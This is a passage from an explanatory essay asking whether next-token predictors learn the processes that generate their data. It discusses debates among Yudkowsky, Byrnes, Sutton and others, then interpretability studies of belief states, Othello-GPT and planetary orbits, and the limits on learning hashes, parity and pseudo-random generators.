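The analogy fits some kinds of text better than others. Decryption is all or nothing, but in medicine, a model will predict hospital reports slightly better with each fact it learns about what affects ammonia levels. Christiano's game doesn't show whether most text is more like decryption or medicine.

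### Finished text and the work behind it

If models learn mainly by copying, what they learn depends on what the text contains. In *Process vs. Product* (2023), the blogger Steve Newman points out that models see the results of people's work but hardly ever the work itself. GPT-4's training text probably included the Sherlock Holmes stories, but it included nothing about how Arthur Conan Doyle came up with the plots. It also included plenty of working computer code but little of the debugging. Teachers show children a procedure for long multiplication and have them practice it, while a model reads "3523 × 5573 = 19,633,679" and has to discover the procedure. Newman asked GPT-4 for this product ten times, and it was wrong every time.

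Yudkowsky uses the missing drafts to show how much a predictor would have to do, while Newman takes them as a reason to doubt that it will succeed. These claims are compatible, since a task can require work that the predictor never learns to do.

Newman also thought that training puts too much weight on style. He cited a Microsoft researcher's remark that reasoning comes up only once every twenty or thirty words. A model might therefore use much of its capacity to match millions of writing styles. He expected that developers would need to train models on the process of doing complex tasks, either by recording people at work or by letting the model try things and rewarding success. He mentioned a Google coding tool that had learned from programmers' successive edits. It built up a program from a blank file in roughly the order a programmer would.

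Newman considered whether models would simply learn to talk themselves through hard problems. He was skeptical, and thought even this would probably take training on each kind of task. In 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described models that try one approach to a math problem, identify it as wrong and start again, and that had reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Newman underestimated how well talking through a problem would work, but he was right that it would take more than predicting finished text, since reinforcement learning played a large part in producing these models.

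In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in Science, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) take the emphasis on copying further, arguing that it is a mistake to think of language models as intelligent agents at all. They see the models as more like writing, libraries or markets, which let people use information that others have gathered. Someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote. Because training makes a model match the probabilities of its text on average, the researchers expect it to be most accurate in common situations and least accurate in rare or new ones. The loss sum supports this expectation, since rare text contributes so little to the average.

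The statistician Cosma Shalizi, one of the four authors, explains in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025) why a model can respond sensibly to a prompt that nobody has written before. The model has learned which differences between texts to ignore, so it can continue the new prompt as it would similar ones. Shalizi borrows a distinction from the historian Jacques Barzun between intelligence, which belongs to a living person, and intellect, which is the stored product of many people's intelligence. Others can use intellect without being able to recreate it, as when millions of people learn an alphabet they could never have invented. On Shalizi's account, language models offer stored intellect. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), he and Farrell call it a category error to see the models as self-motivated agents in the making.

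None of this implies that models can't outperform humans. A model could be worse at rare diseases than at common ones and still be better at both than most doctors. Farrell and colleagues themselves suggest that people could use large models to find patterns "invisible to any particular human", much as a model might find a pattern in the bat farmers' records that none of the doctors had noticed. Calling something a social technology doesn't limit what it can do, either. Shalizi points out that markets and scientific disciplines achieve things beyond any individual mind, though he has no idea what the equivalent achievements would be for language models, if there are any.

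### When observations become behavior

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes imagines an AI that outputs a step in a skillful plan. Random output would almost never contain such a step, so it needs an explanation. For current language models, he says, 99% of the explanation is that a human would output the same thing in similar circumstances.

His argument starts from an oddity of next-token training. When the next letter in the training text is an "a", training makes the model more likely to output an "a" in that context, so the observation directly becomes behavior. Nothing like this happens when you hear someone speak. Your brain may learn to expect the sound, but saying it yourself requires separate commands to your mouth, and you have to want to say it. You are more likely to try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up, and less likely if you despise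 them.

Byrnes thinks Yudkowsky is picturing models as working like human minds, which predict something and separately decide what to do about it. That would explain why Yudkowsky keeps comparing models to an actress behind a character. A program samples directly from a base model's prediction, with no separate step in which the model chooses whether to act on it.

This is a fair objection to the actress analogy. It is weaker against the claim that prediction can teach superhuman abilities, because it concerns how a network turns a prediction into output, not how it made the prediction. A network that had worked out, by some method unknown to medicine, that a patient's ammonia was normal would also output "normal" without any further decision.

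To support the 99%, Byrnes gives made-up but plausible chances of a model producing a correct proof of a difficult theorem. These chances are easier to compare in bits, where each doubling counts as one bit.

| Stage of training | Chance of a correct proof | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | 10⁻⁵⁰ | |
| After next-token training | 0.1% | 156.1 |
| After reinforcement learning from human or AI ratings | 1% | 3.3 |
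| After reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 30% | 4.9 |

Next-token training accounts for 95% of the total bits here. But many of those bits go toward writing readable mathematics, a skill that nobody disputes models learn from people. The last eight bits raise the model's success rate from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 10, which would surely matter to a mathematician.

We also can't use the table to decide between Byrnes's view and Yudkowsky's, because it shows what next-token training contributed, and both views are about next-token training. If a network had discovered mathematics that nobody had ever written down, because doing so helped it predict proofs, the 156 bits would include that discovery.

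Byrnes added the caveats that models don't always generalize as people would and that much of the training text consists of fiction or dumps of data. He also said the rule might stop holding if developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he maintained that the abilities of language models come almost entirely from imitation. A reader objected that reinforcement learning already makes up a growing share of training. The reader also asked why imitation should be a limit at all, since people invented writing and science, and a perfect imitator of people could therefore invent things too.

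Byrnes replied that language models clearly capture deep and broad knowledge, and that he isn't one of those who call them parrots. But he thinks they can't imitate the way a person changes through learning. A model trained on the diaries of a thousand people who each spend a month on category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, would learn the subject and every common beginner's mistake. Byrnes doesn't think it would learn the general ability to make sense of an unfamiliar subject. He imagines sealing millions of today's language models in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years, and thinks they couldn't build up science from nothing as humans did. This is mostly a claim about what a model can learn after its training ends, so it could be true even if next-token training had already taken the model past human experts in medicine.

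Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, is more dismissive. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), he told Patel that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. Patel answered that predicting the next token and adjusting to the surprise sounds like predicting what will happen. Sutton disagreed. He said that the next token is an action, something the model should say, and that the model makes no real prediction about how the world will respond and doesn't change if the response is unexpected.

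Sutton's distinction works well for conversation but less well for reports. Whether a doctor writes "normal" or "elevated" depends on the patient's blood, so a model can't predict what the doctor will write without, to some extent, predicting what happened. Sutton's argument about action is stronger. The training text records the consequences of other people's choices, but next-token training never shows a model the consequences its own choices would have had. He also told Patel that mathematics is different, because a system there can have the goal of finding a proof and work out the consequences by computation. In another interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he put language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence.

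### How far rare gains add up

The larger a network is, the less each additional parameter improves its predictions, so the more parameters it can devote to a rare ability. By the Chinchilla formula, the ability worth 0.00000004 bits per token would justify using about 100,000 parameters in a network of a hundred billion, and about 2.3 million in a network of a trillion. A network learns the common patterns first, and further improvement then has to come from rarer ones. Cognitive economy therefore affects the order in which a network learns things, but it doesn't imply that learning stops at human level, because the calculation doesn't depend on what humans can do.

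Many useful abilities are also needed far more often than hash inversion. If reasoning matters for one word in 25, in line with the estimate Newman passed on, a model that saved one bit on each of those words would save an average of 0.04 bits per word. That is about a million times the saving from inverting the hash. Keeping track of causes, quantities or people's beliefs helps predict news stories, novels and medical records, so it can justify using a large share of the network's capacity.

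In the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Ward A makes a similar point using the example of a science fiction author who cares only about writing better stories and, in the process, comes to rival the top scientists in every field. Likewise, GPT-4 rivaled people at many of the things they care about.

AGI Friday gives a small example of what the change might look like. Its writer asked an old Llama model how many faces each half has when you cut a six-faced cube in half. The model answered three, as if asked to halve the number six. Newer models answer correctly, which takes something more like a picture of the cube. But they have also had far more reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of next-token training.

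Even a general ability may help predict people only up to a point. The commenter titotal imagined a future GPT that had learned chess purely from human games. To predict Magnus Carlsen's next move, it would need a brilliant understanding of chess, but it would learn to play as humans do, and the chess program Stockfish would easily beat it. Shlomi replied that if the records named the winner before listing the moves, someone could tell the model that White wins and have it supply the game, which might bring out superhuman play. But titotal considered this still pattern matching on human games. What the model learns can therefore depend on how people record the games. Training on the moves alone rewards it for reproducing Carlsen's mistakes, while putting the result first also rewards it for knowing which moves tend to win.

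### Where the two views part

Yudkowsky and his critics agree about the scoring rule, so their remaining disagreements are about what networks learn. A network trained to predict the output of some process may learn the process itself, or a shortcut that works on the training data and fails elsewhere. Christiano's game also raises the question of whether gradient descent can find a method when partial progress doesn't improve the score, as with hashes and factoring.

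For text that reports what someone observed, his test compares the forecasts a model makes directly with those it makes by writing out human reasoning. If models predict mostly by imitating human reasoning, the written reasoning should usually give much better forecasts, and a model trained only on human work should rarely outdo the best people in its training text. Yudkowsky's argument is more compatible with the opposite result in both cases.

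We also don't know how well models can predict particular people, including their mistakes, or whether they do it by re-enacting what those people do. Someone could accept that models will surpass us and still expect them to think much as we do. Only evidence about the inside of the network can settle whether they do.

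## Do predictors learn the process that produced the data?

Nobody can write down the whole process behind a hospital report, so it is hard to tell whether a network that predicts such reports has learned that process or a shortcut. Researchers avoid this problem by creating the process themselves, as a program that produces sequences. They train a network to predict the next token in those sequences, then look inside the network for parts of the program that never appeared in the training data.

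### A machine with hidden states

A hidden Markov model is a simple machine that produces a sequence of tokens by moving among a fixed set of states. At each step it emits a token and may move to a different state, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. The states are called hidden because an observer sees only the tokens.

A simple machine has two states, A and B, and prints only the letters x and y. It prints x 90% of the time in state A and 30% of the time in state B. After each letter, it has a 20% chance of switching states. Someone who knows this but hasn't seen any letters yet should assign each state a 50% probability.

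Now the machine prints x. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it was in state A when it did so is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = 0.75$$

It may have switched since then, so the probability that it is in A now is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65. The next letter is therefore x with probability 0.65 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.3 = 0.69, up from 0.60 before the first letter. The observer repeats this calculation after every letter, starting from the latest probability of A.

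| Letters so far | Probability of state A | Probability that the next letter is x |
|---|---|---|
| none | 50% | 60% |
| x | 65% | 69% |
| y | 27.5% | 46.5% |
| xx | 70.9% | 72.5% |
| xy | 32.6% | 49.5% |
| yx | 51.9% | 61.2% |
| yy | 23.1% | 43.9% |

The same update works for any number of states. Write η for the list of probabilities the observer gives to the states, and T⁽ˣ⁾ for a table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a machine in state i emits x and moves to state j. Then

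$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

where the denominator adds up the entries of the numerator, so that the new probabilities sum to 1. Researchers call each such list a belief state.

The two-state machine is always in either A or B, but its best predictor needs far more than two belief states. With these numbers, no two histories of the same length lead to the same probabilities, so after ten letters the observer can be in any of 1,024 belief states. A predictor that merged some of them would get some probabilities slightly wrong.

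*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives two more examples of sequences that take more structure to predict than to generate. One machine emits two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, and starts again. It needs five states to produce this sequence, but predicting it takes 36 belief states, because someone who starts watching partway through must also work out where the machine is in its cycle. The other machine, called Mess3, has only three states, but a predictor's possible belief states form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

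This is a precise but modest version of Yudkowsky's claim that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. The extra states only track the predictor's uncertainty, and anyone with a calculator can update them, so the examples don't show that prediction requires superhuman intelligence.

### Belief states inside small transformers

Shai and colleagues then tested whether a network trained on these sequences would learn to track belief states without seeing the hidden states. They used a tiny transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with four layers and room for ten tokens of input. For every possible input, they computed the correct belief state and recorded the network's activations, the 64 numbers it computes at each position. They used linear regression to look for weighted sums of the activations that would give the correct probabilities.

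For Mess3, plotting the result reproduced the fractal. A regression with 64 input variables can find patterns that aren't there, so the researchers ran several controls. A regression fitted on 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the plot collapsed to a point in the middle. The fractal also appeared gradually during training, as the loss fell.

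The five-state machine provides a stricter test. Many of its 36 belief states give the same probabilities for the next bit, so a network that represented only those probabilities could merge them. Shai and colleagues found that the network kept them separate. Distances between belief states in the network matched the correct distances with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match, while next-bit probabilities alone gave an R² of only 0.31. Keeping the extra distinctions lowers the loss because they affect later bits.

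The regression shows that the information is there, but not how the network computes it. The exact calculation goes one letter at a time, and each step needs the result of the step before, but a transformer processes all positions in parallel, with a fixed number of layers. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) explains how transformers trained on Mess3 and its variants get around this. The computation starts in attention, the part of a layer that collects information from earlier tokens. Attention adds up a separate correction for each earlier token, calculated as if that token were the only one, and the corrections shrink exponentially with distance.

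For example, after the two-state machine produces "xy", the y on its own would lower the probability of state A from 50% to 27.5%, a correction of −22.5 points. The x on its own would have raised it by 15 points, but the machine has had another chance to switch since then, which reduces that correction to 9 points. Adding both corrections to 50% gives 36.5%, fairly close to the exact 32.6%. In the trained networks, the next part of the layer turns this kind of rough sum into something much closer to the correct belief state.

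*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) includes a theoretical construction in which the number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length, so longer chains of updates needn't require impractically deep networks. The construction shows that a transformer could work this way, but not that training would produce one that does.

### Othello and the local rules

The best-known experiment of this kind is an older one that uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and every move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change color. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. They gave it each game only as a list of the squares played, using 60 unrelated tokens to stand for the squares, with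 no rules and no picture of the board.

Othello-GPT's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. Memorized games don't explain this accuracy, because the error rate rose only to 0.02% when Li and colleagues removed every training game that began with one particular move out of the four possible openings.

Li and colleagues then trained probes, small separate networks that predict the contents of each square from Othello-GPT's activations. The best probe was wrong about 1.7% of squares, against roughly 26% for probes of an untrained network. They also edited the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. Othello-GPT's predicted moves changed to suit the new board, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if the edits had made no difference. The edits also worked for boards that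 no legal game can reach, so Othello-GPT was using its representation of the board to choose moves.

Simple linear probes did badly at first. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025), other researchers got them above 99% accuracy by having them classify each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move, instead of whether it was black or white. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares such probes with guesses made from the moves without working out which discs change color, and finds the strongest evidence that the board is represented when discs are labeled "mine or yours". In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and found the board layout in all of them.

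A world model here means a representation of both the state of something and its rules. Othello-GPT clearly represents the state, but its version of the rules looks odd. Singh and colleagues describe a neuron that roughly marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's whenever someone has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. This is often right, but the move on A4 may have captured discs in another direction instead.

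Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically and found compact ones that describe 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer. To test whether these neurons affect the network's predictions, they switched off the ones linked to one pattern of discs that makes a move legal. For squares away from the center, the move's probability fell below a hundredth of its former value in 7.7% of the positions where that pattern applied, and in 0.8% of those where a different pattern made the move legal. The neurons contribute in the way their rules suggest, but the network usually had other ways of identifying the legal move.

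Some researchers describe Othello-GPT as a set of heuristics, many local rules that each work most of the time, with no single general rule for capturing discs. This is less different from a world model than it sounds. Eight layers can't replay up to 60 moves one after another, so a network of this kind has to run many local checks in parallel. Even a short Othello program checks individual squares when it runs. If the local rules together give the right answer on every board, it matters little that nobody can summarize them in a sentence.

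Predictors don't always fully learn the process that produced the data, and their errors can show this. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) found that the total probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves stays low but climbs to 7.1% late in the game. The paper also describes earlier work on a version trained on human championship games. That version predicted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. There were only about 140,000 human games, less than 1% of the number in the set of random games, and good players don't visit boards at random. Either fact could explain why this version learned a less consistent game.

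### Testing a model by what it learns next

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, proposed a test that doesn't require reading activations. Someone who understands Newton's laws and someone who has memorized orbits will generalize from a few new measurements in different ways. A learner's inductive bias is the set of assumptions it relies on to go beyond its examples, so Vafa and colleagues call their test an inductive bias probe.

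For Othello, the researchers gave every board a random label of 0 or 1. They took a network already trained to predict moves, briefly trained it further on 100 move sequences labeled according to the boards they led to, and recorded its answers for other sequences. They did this 100 times, starting from the original network with new random labels each time. There is no correct answer for a board whose label the network hasn't seen. But if the network generalizes by board, two sequences that lead to the same board should get the same answer in every run, and sequences that lead to different boards should often get different answers.

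The transformer trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. By this measure, learning to predict moves had made the network no better at generalizing by board, and worse at telling different boards apart.

Vafa and colleagues suspected that the trained network was grouping boards by which moves they allow. Its outputs for two different boards were indeed more alike when both had the same legal moves. That grouping is enough to predict the next move, but not the move after it.

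This result is compatible with the earlier ones. A network can represent the board in its activations and use it to choose moves, yet not rely on it when learning random labels from a hundred examples. Random labels are also a strange thing to learn, and Vafa and colleagues tried more natural tasks too, such as judging whether black or white has more discs. On that task, the transformer trained on Othello moves reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for the one without that training, so predicting moves had clearly taught it something useful about boards.

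### Orbits without forces

The same researchers ran a more famous experiment on planets. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses, which is enough to predict where a planet will be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the planet and the sun that depends on their masses and the distance between them:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that can predict orbits has learned Newtonian mechanics. They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. On solar systems it had never seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet stays where it is.

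They then trained the network further to output the force on each planet. After seeing 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They also trained it on thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression, a method that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, to find out what law its answers followed. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas. One of them was

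$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\, m_1))$$

which doesn't involve distance at all.

A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so no predictor could work out the force from positions alone. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two force measurements from each test system in the training data. Only the distance changes within a system, so a learner using an inverse-square law could calculate the other forces. They also gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that copies the answer from the most similar examples. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from that method's predictions in all five samples.

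Excellent predictions therefore don't guarantee that a network has found the law behind the data. But this network's training never rewarded it for knowing about forces. Kepler's ellipses predict a planet's next position as well as Newton's law does, so a network that had learned them could fail the force test and still have learned something true about the process.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found that transformers can learn either description. They first identified a problem with the original network. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbors. It learned this only partly, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Without accurate distances, the network had little chance of computing a force that depends on distance.

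Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers for the coordinates instead, on a simplified set of orbits. They also added noise to the inputs during training so that the network learned to tolerate its own small errors. They then varied how many past positions the network could use, and used linear probes to test how well its activations encoded the shape of the ellipse and the force.

| Positions the network can use | R² for the ellipse | R² for the force |
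|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

The network fitted an ellipse when it had a long history of positions and computed the force when it had only two. The ellipse version also predicted better, because a curve fitted to many points is less affected by noise. So the version with lower error had less of what a physicist would call understanding. Liu and colleagues speculate that only the force version would handle situations unlike any in its training, but their probes can't show this. The probes also don't show whether either version would pass the inductive bias probe.

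These results count against a simple reading of Sutskever's remark that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality behind it. Training favors whichever description predicts best from the information available, and several may predict almost equally well.

### From artificial data to human text

Each network described so far learned from a single artificial source. Shai and colleagues used machines with three to five states and two or three tokens. They point out that a full belief state for a real board game, let alone a language, would have more dimensions than the network's activations, so the network would have to compress it. Two studies from 2026 get closer to ordinary language models.

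In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) hid a known process inside ordinary-looking prose. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while a program nudged the model's activations in one of eight directions, which each slightly altered its choice of words. The directions were ordered in a ring, and about every 20 tokens the program switched to one of the current direction's two neighbors. Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-parameter model on the text alone.

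Each token carried only about 0.1 bits of evidence about the current direction. An ideal observer who knew the entire process could identify the direction 76% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. A linear probe of the new model was right 58% of the time. Accuracy on the same documents was 52% for a model trained on text in which the direction could jump anywhere on the ring. Most of the skill therefore evidently came from recognizing how each direction affected the wording, and learning the order of the ring added a little. Still, next-token training had led the model to detect a hidden cause that was only a weak influence among the many that shape a text.

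In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six existing language models, without further training, long strings of letters from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of which they had designed for the study. The language models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then leveled off. By then, linear probes could recover the correct belief states, with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99 depending on the model and the process. When the researchers replaced the belief state in the activations with a different one, the predictions shifted to match.

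This is the best evidence that the findings apply beyond toy networks. Models trained on ordinary text inferred an unfamiliar process from the prompt and tracked its hidden state, which people don't do when they write. But the predictions of a nine-billion-parameter model were typically only about as accurate as those of a formula that uses the last three to five letters. Balcells and colleagues also chose processes that such models predict well, so results may be worse for other processes.

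Vafa and colleagues tried a small version of their orbit test on three assistants from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at ten of them, without being told that the numbers were forces. Most of their estimates of the force at the other times were poor. All three had read Newton's law many times and could surely have stated it if asked, but they didn't apply it here, which is a different failure from never having learned it.

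Large language models could do better or worse than the toy networks. One reason to expect better is that a language model has to predict every kind of text with limited capacity, which should favor general rules that help in many places. Othello-GPT has 25 million parameters for one board game, so it has room for separate local rules. Another reason is that text is more varied. The orbit network saw only orbits, while a model trained on text also reads about tides, satellites and falling objects, all of which Newton's law explains. None of these experiments tests whether that variety helps.

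Human text, however, resembles the championship games more than the random ones. People write mostly about a narrow range of situations, so a shortcut can work for a long time before it fails. Nearly every token from the artificial machines also reveals a little about their hidden state, whereas text may contain no usable clue to its hidden causes, and the output of a good random-number generator is designed to contain none. Predictors will most likely learn fairly accurate world models of things that people describe often and from many angles, and use heuristics for much of the rest.

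## Hashes, factoring and pseudo-random numbers

A network learns a skill from next-token training only if the skill lowers the loss, a forward pass can carry it out, and gradient descent can find it. Inverting the hash in Yudkowsky's example would lower the loss by 37.6 bits on eight random letters, but a forward pass cannot carry out the inversion and gradient descent cannot find a way to do it.

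### What fits into one forward pass

Cryptographers intend a secure hash to be a one-way function, easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also establish that P ≠ NP, which is still open. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI proved an algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP, but 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, cites an Oxford researcher's view that P versus NP itself needs new mathematical methods. For now, we believe good hashes are hard to invert mainly because people have tried to invert them and failed.

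A computer can recover a string of eight lowercase letters from its hash simply by trying all 209 billion possibilities. A standard hash function such as SHA-256 takes very roughly 3,000 simple operations, so the whole search takes about 6 × 10¹⁴. A forward pass for one token through a network with a hundred billion parameters takes about two operations per parameter, or 2 × 10¹¹. The search would therefore need as much arithmetic as about 3,000 forward passes, even if the network could devote all of its arithmetic to hashing. A good graphics card can finish the search in under a minute. Each extra letter makes it 26 times longer.

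SHA-256 also has to be computed in order, because each of its 64 rounds needs the result of the one before. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of such steps in sequence.

Computer scientists make this precise by comparing transformers with circuits built from simple logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, if the number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the input. (A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1.) Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey proofs that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and realistic numerical precision can solve only problems in TC⁰. The basic proof replaces each layer with a small circuit and joins the circuits. The resulting circuit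 has a fixed depth because the number of layers is fixed. Making the layers wider is not a practical way around this limit, because the width would probably have to grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the text, according to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025).

These theorems are weaker than they may sound. Kolaitis and Sengupta list as an open question whether TC⁰ is smaller than PTIME, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Most researchers believe it is. The theorems also describe what happens as inputs get longer, whereas our hash always has 64 digits, so a large enough network could store the answers. At 37.6 bits each, the 209 billion strings would take about a terabyte, roughly five times the size of a hundred billion 16-bit parameters.

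A model can easily memorize a few popular answers, though. Many web pages give the hash of "password" under MD5, an older hash function, and a model can learn that pair as it learns the capital of Kenya. Even without memorizing any hashes, a model might learn that tutorials nearly always use one of a thousand or so common strings. If it treated those as equally likely, its loss on the string would be about 10 bits. A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* made a similar point about hashes of predictable text. So a chatbot that correctly "reverses" a well-known hash has probably memorized the answer. A fair test would use the hash of letters that someone had just picked at random.

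### No credit for being nearly right

Changing one letter of a string changes about half the bits of its hash, with no visible pattern. A guess that gets seven of eight letters right therefore has a hash no closer to the target than that of any other wrong guess. A partial method for inverting a hash is unlikely to lower the loss, so gradient descent has no signal to guide it toward a complete method.

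Christiano's encrypted game of rock paper scissors relied on this idea, and researchers have studied it closely using a much simpler problem called parity. Someone secretly chooses positions in a list of bits, and the answer for any list is whether those positions contain an odd or even number of 1s. Suppose the secret positions are the first and third, and a learner guesses the first, second and third. The learner will give the right answer whenever the second bit is 0, which is half the time. Every wrong set of positions gives the right answer exactly half the time, however many of the secret positions it includes.

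Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, worked out the consequences for training. A list of d bits allows 2ᵈ possible secrets. They proved that the variance of the gradient, which measures how much it differs from one secret to another, is at most

$$\frac{G^2}{2^d}$$

where G measures how sensitive the network's output is to its parameters. For 30 bits the denominator is over a billion, so the gradient is almost the same whatever the secret is. In their experiments, at around 30 bits the networks made no progress beyond chance in a reasonable time.

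The networks were large enough to compute any parity in a forward pass, but gradient descent was a poor method for finding the secret. Ordinary algebra finds it from a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of bits.

This is strong evidence, but it doesn't prove that neural networks can never learn parity. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that someone with the right algorithm could reconstruct the secret from the gradients on individual random inputs. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that parity is difficult because the secret is random. A suitable network can learn the parity of all the bits in a list.

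Transformers have also struggled to work out a parity from examples in the prompt. In *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs* (2023), they made no progress in training even when only two of ten bits mattered. A simpler network, trained by gradient descent on as many examples as the prompt contained, was almost perfect.

Hashes combine many operations of this kind. *Using fuzzy bits and neural networks to partially invert few rounds* (2019) describes small networks trained to invert weakened versions of common hash functions. The networks could sometimes invert SHA-1 when it was cut from 80 rounds to one. With two rounds they got at least ten bits wrong, and with more rounds they got most bits wrong. Today's networks are much larger, but the experiment shows how quickly partial success disappears as rounds are added.

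Parity becomes easy to learn if the training data include the intermediate steps. Suppose the secret consists of eight positions out of sixteen, which allows 12,870 possibilities. Combining the eight bits in pairs gives four results, combining those in pairs gives two, and combining those two gives the answer. Each step depends on just two values, and there are only 120 ways to choose two of the original sixteen bits. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) proves that a one-layer transformer can learn any such parity in a single gradient update if it sees the correct intermediate results during training. It also proves that without those results, no gradient-based method is guaranteed to succeed in a reasonable number of updates, because small errors in the gradients can hide the secret.

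Kim and Suzuki chose the steps themselves and used a network designed for the purpose. Still, their result gives a mathematical basis to Newman's complaint about finished text. Whether a network can learn a skill may depend on whether people wrote down their working, which a list of products and their prime factors leaves out.

### Learning a random-number generator

Computers usually get "random" numbers from a pseudo-random number generator, a program that follows a fixed rule but whose output looks patternless. One of the simplest kinds is the linear congruential generator. It multiplies the last number by a constant a, adds a constant c, and keeps the remainder after dividing by a third constant m, called the modulus:

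$$x_{t+1} = (a x_t + c) \bmod m$$

With a = 5, c = 3, m = 16 and a starting value of 1, the second number is 5 + 3 = 8. The third is the remainder when 43 is divided by 16, which is 11. The first eight are:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1 | 8 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 12 | 15 | 14 |
| In binary | 0001 | 1000 | 1011 | 1010 | 0101 | 1100 | 1111 | 1110 |

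The numbers look irregular, but their binary digits follow a pattern. The last digit alternates between 1 and 0, the last two digits repeat every four numbers, and the last three repeat every eight. Only the first digit takes the full sixteen numbers to repeat.

After seeing 1, 8, 11, 10 and 5, someone who knows that m is 16 but doesn't know a or c can predict every number that follows. Each number is 4 more than the one four places earlier, starting again from 0 after 15, so its last two binary digits are the same.

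Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025) found in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* that transformers learn a method much like this one. A network with a single layer, trained on 100,000 sequences that all had the modulus 2,048, could predict sequences with values of a and c that it had never seen.

1. Each number reached the network as an unrelated token. The network learned to represent numbers by their remainders after division by 2, 4, 8 and so on, which amounts to working out their binary digits.
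2. To predict the next number, it looked back by the largest power of two that the sequence so far allowed. From 2ᵏ places back, it could copy the last k binary digits.
3. It combined this with information from other distances to work out the remaining digits, which follow a simpler pattern when one looks only at every 2ᵏ-th number.

The network's accuracy jumped each time the position in the sequence reached a new power of two, as expected if it were using this method. When the researchers blocked every connection except the strongest one, the network could still copy the last digits but could no longer work out the higher ones.

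Early in training, the network could predict only sequences that repeated within its context, which it did by copying. It learned the general method later and quite suddenly. Using two layers and a different way of splitting numbers into tokens, Tao and colleagues got perfect accuracy on test sequences with a modulus of 2³², about 4.3 billion. The number of terms the network needed in its context grew roughly as the fourth root of the modulus, so a modulus 16 times larger required about twice as many.

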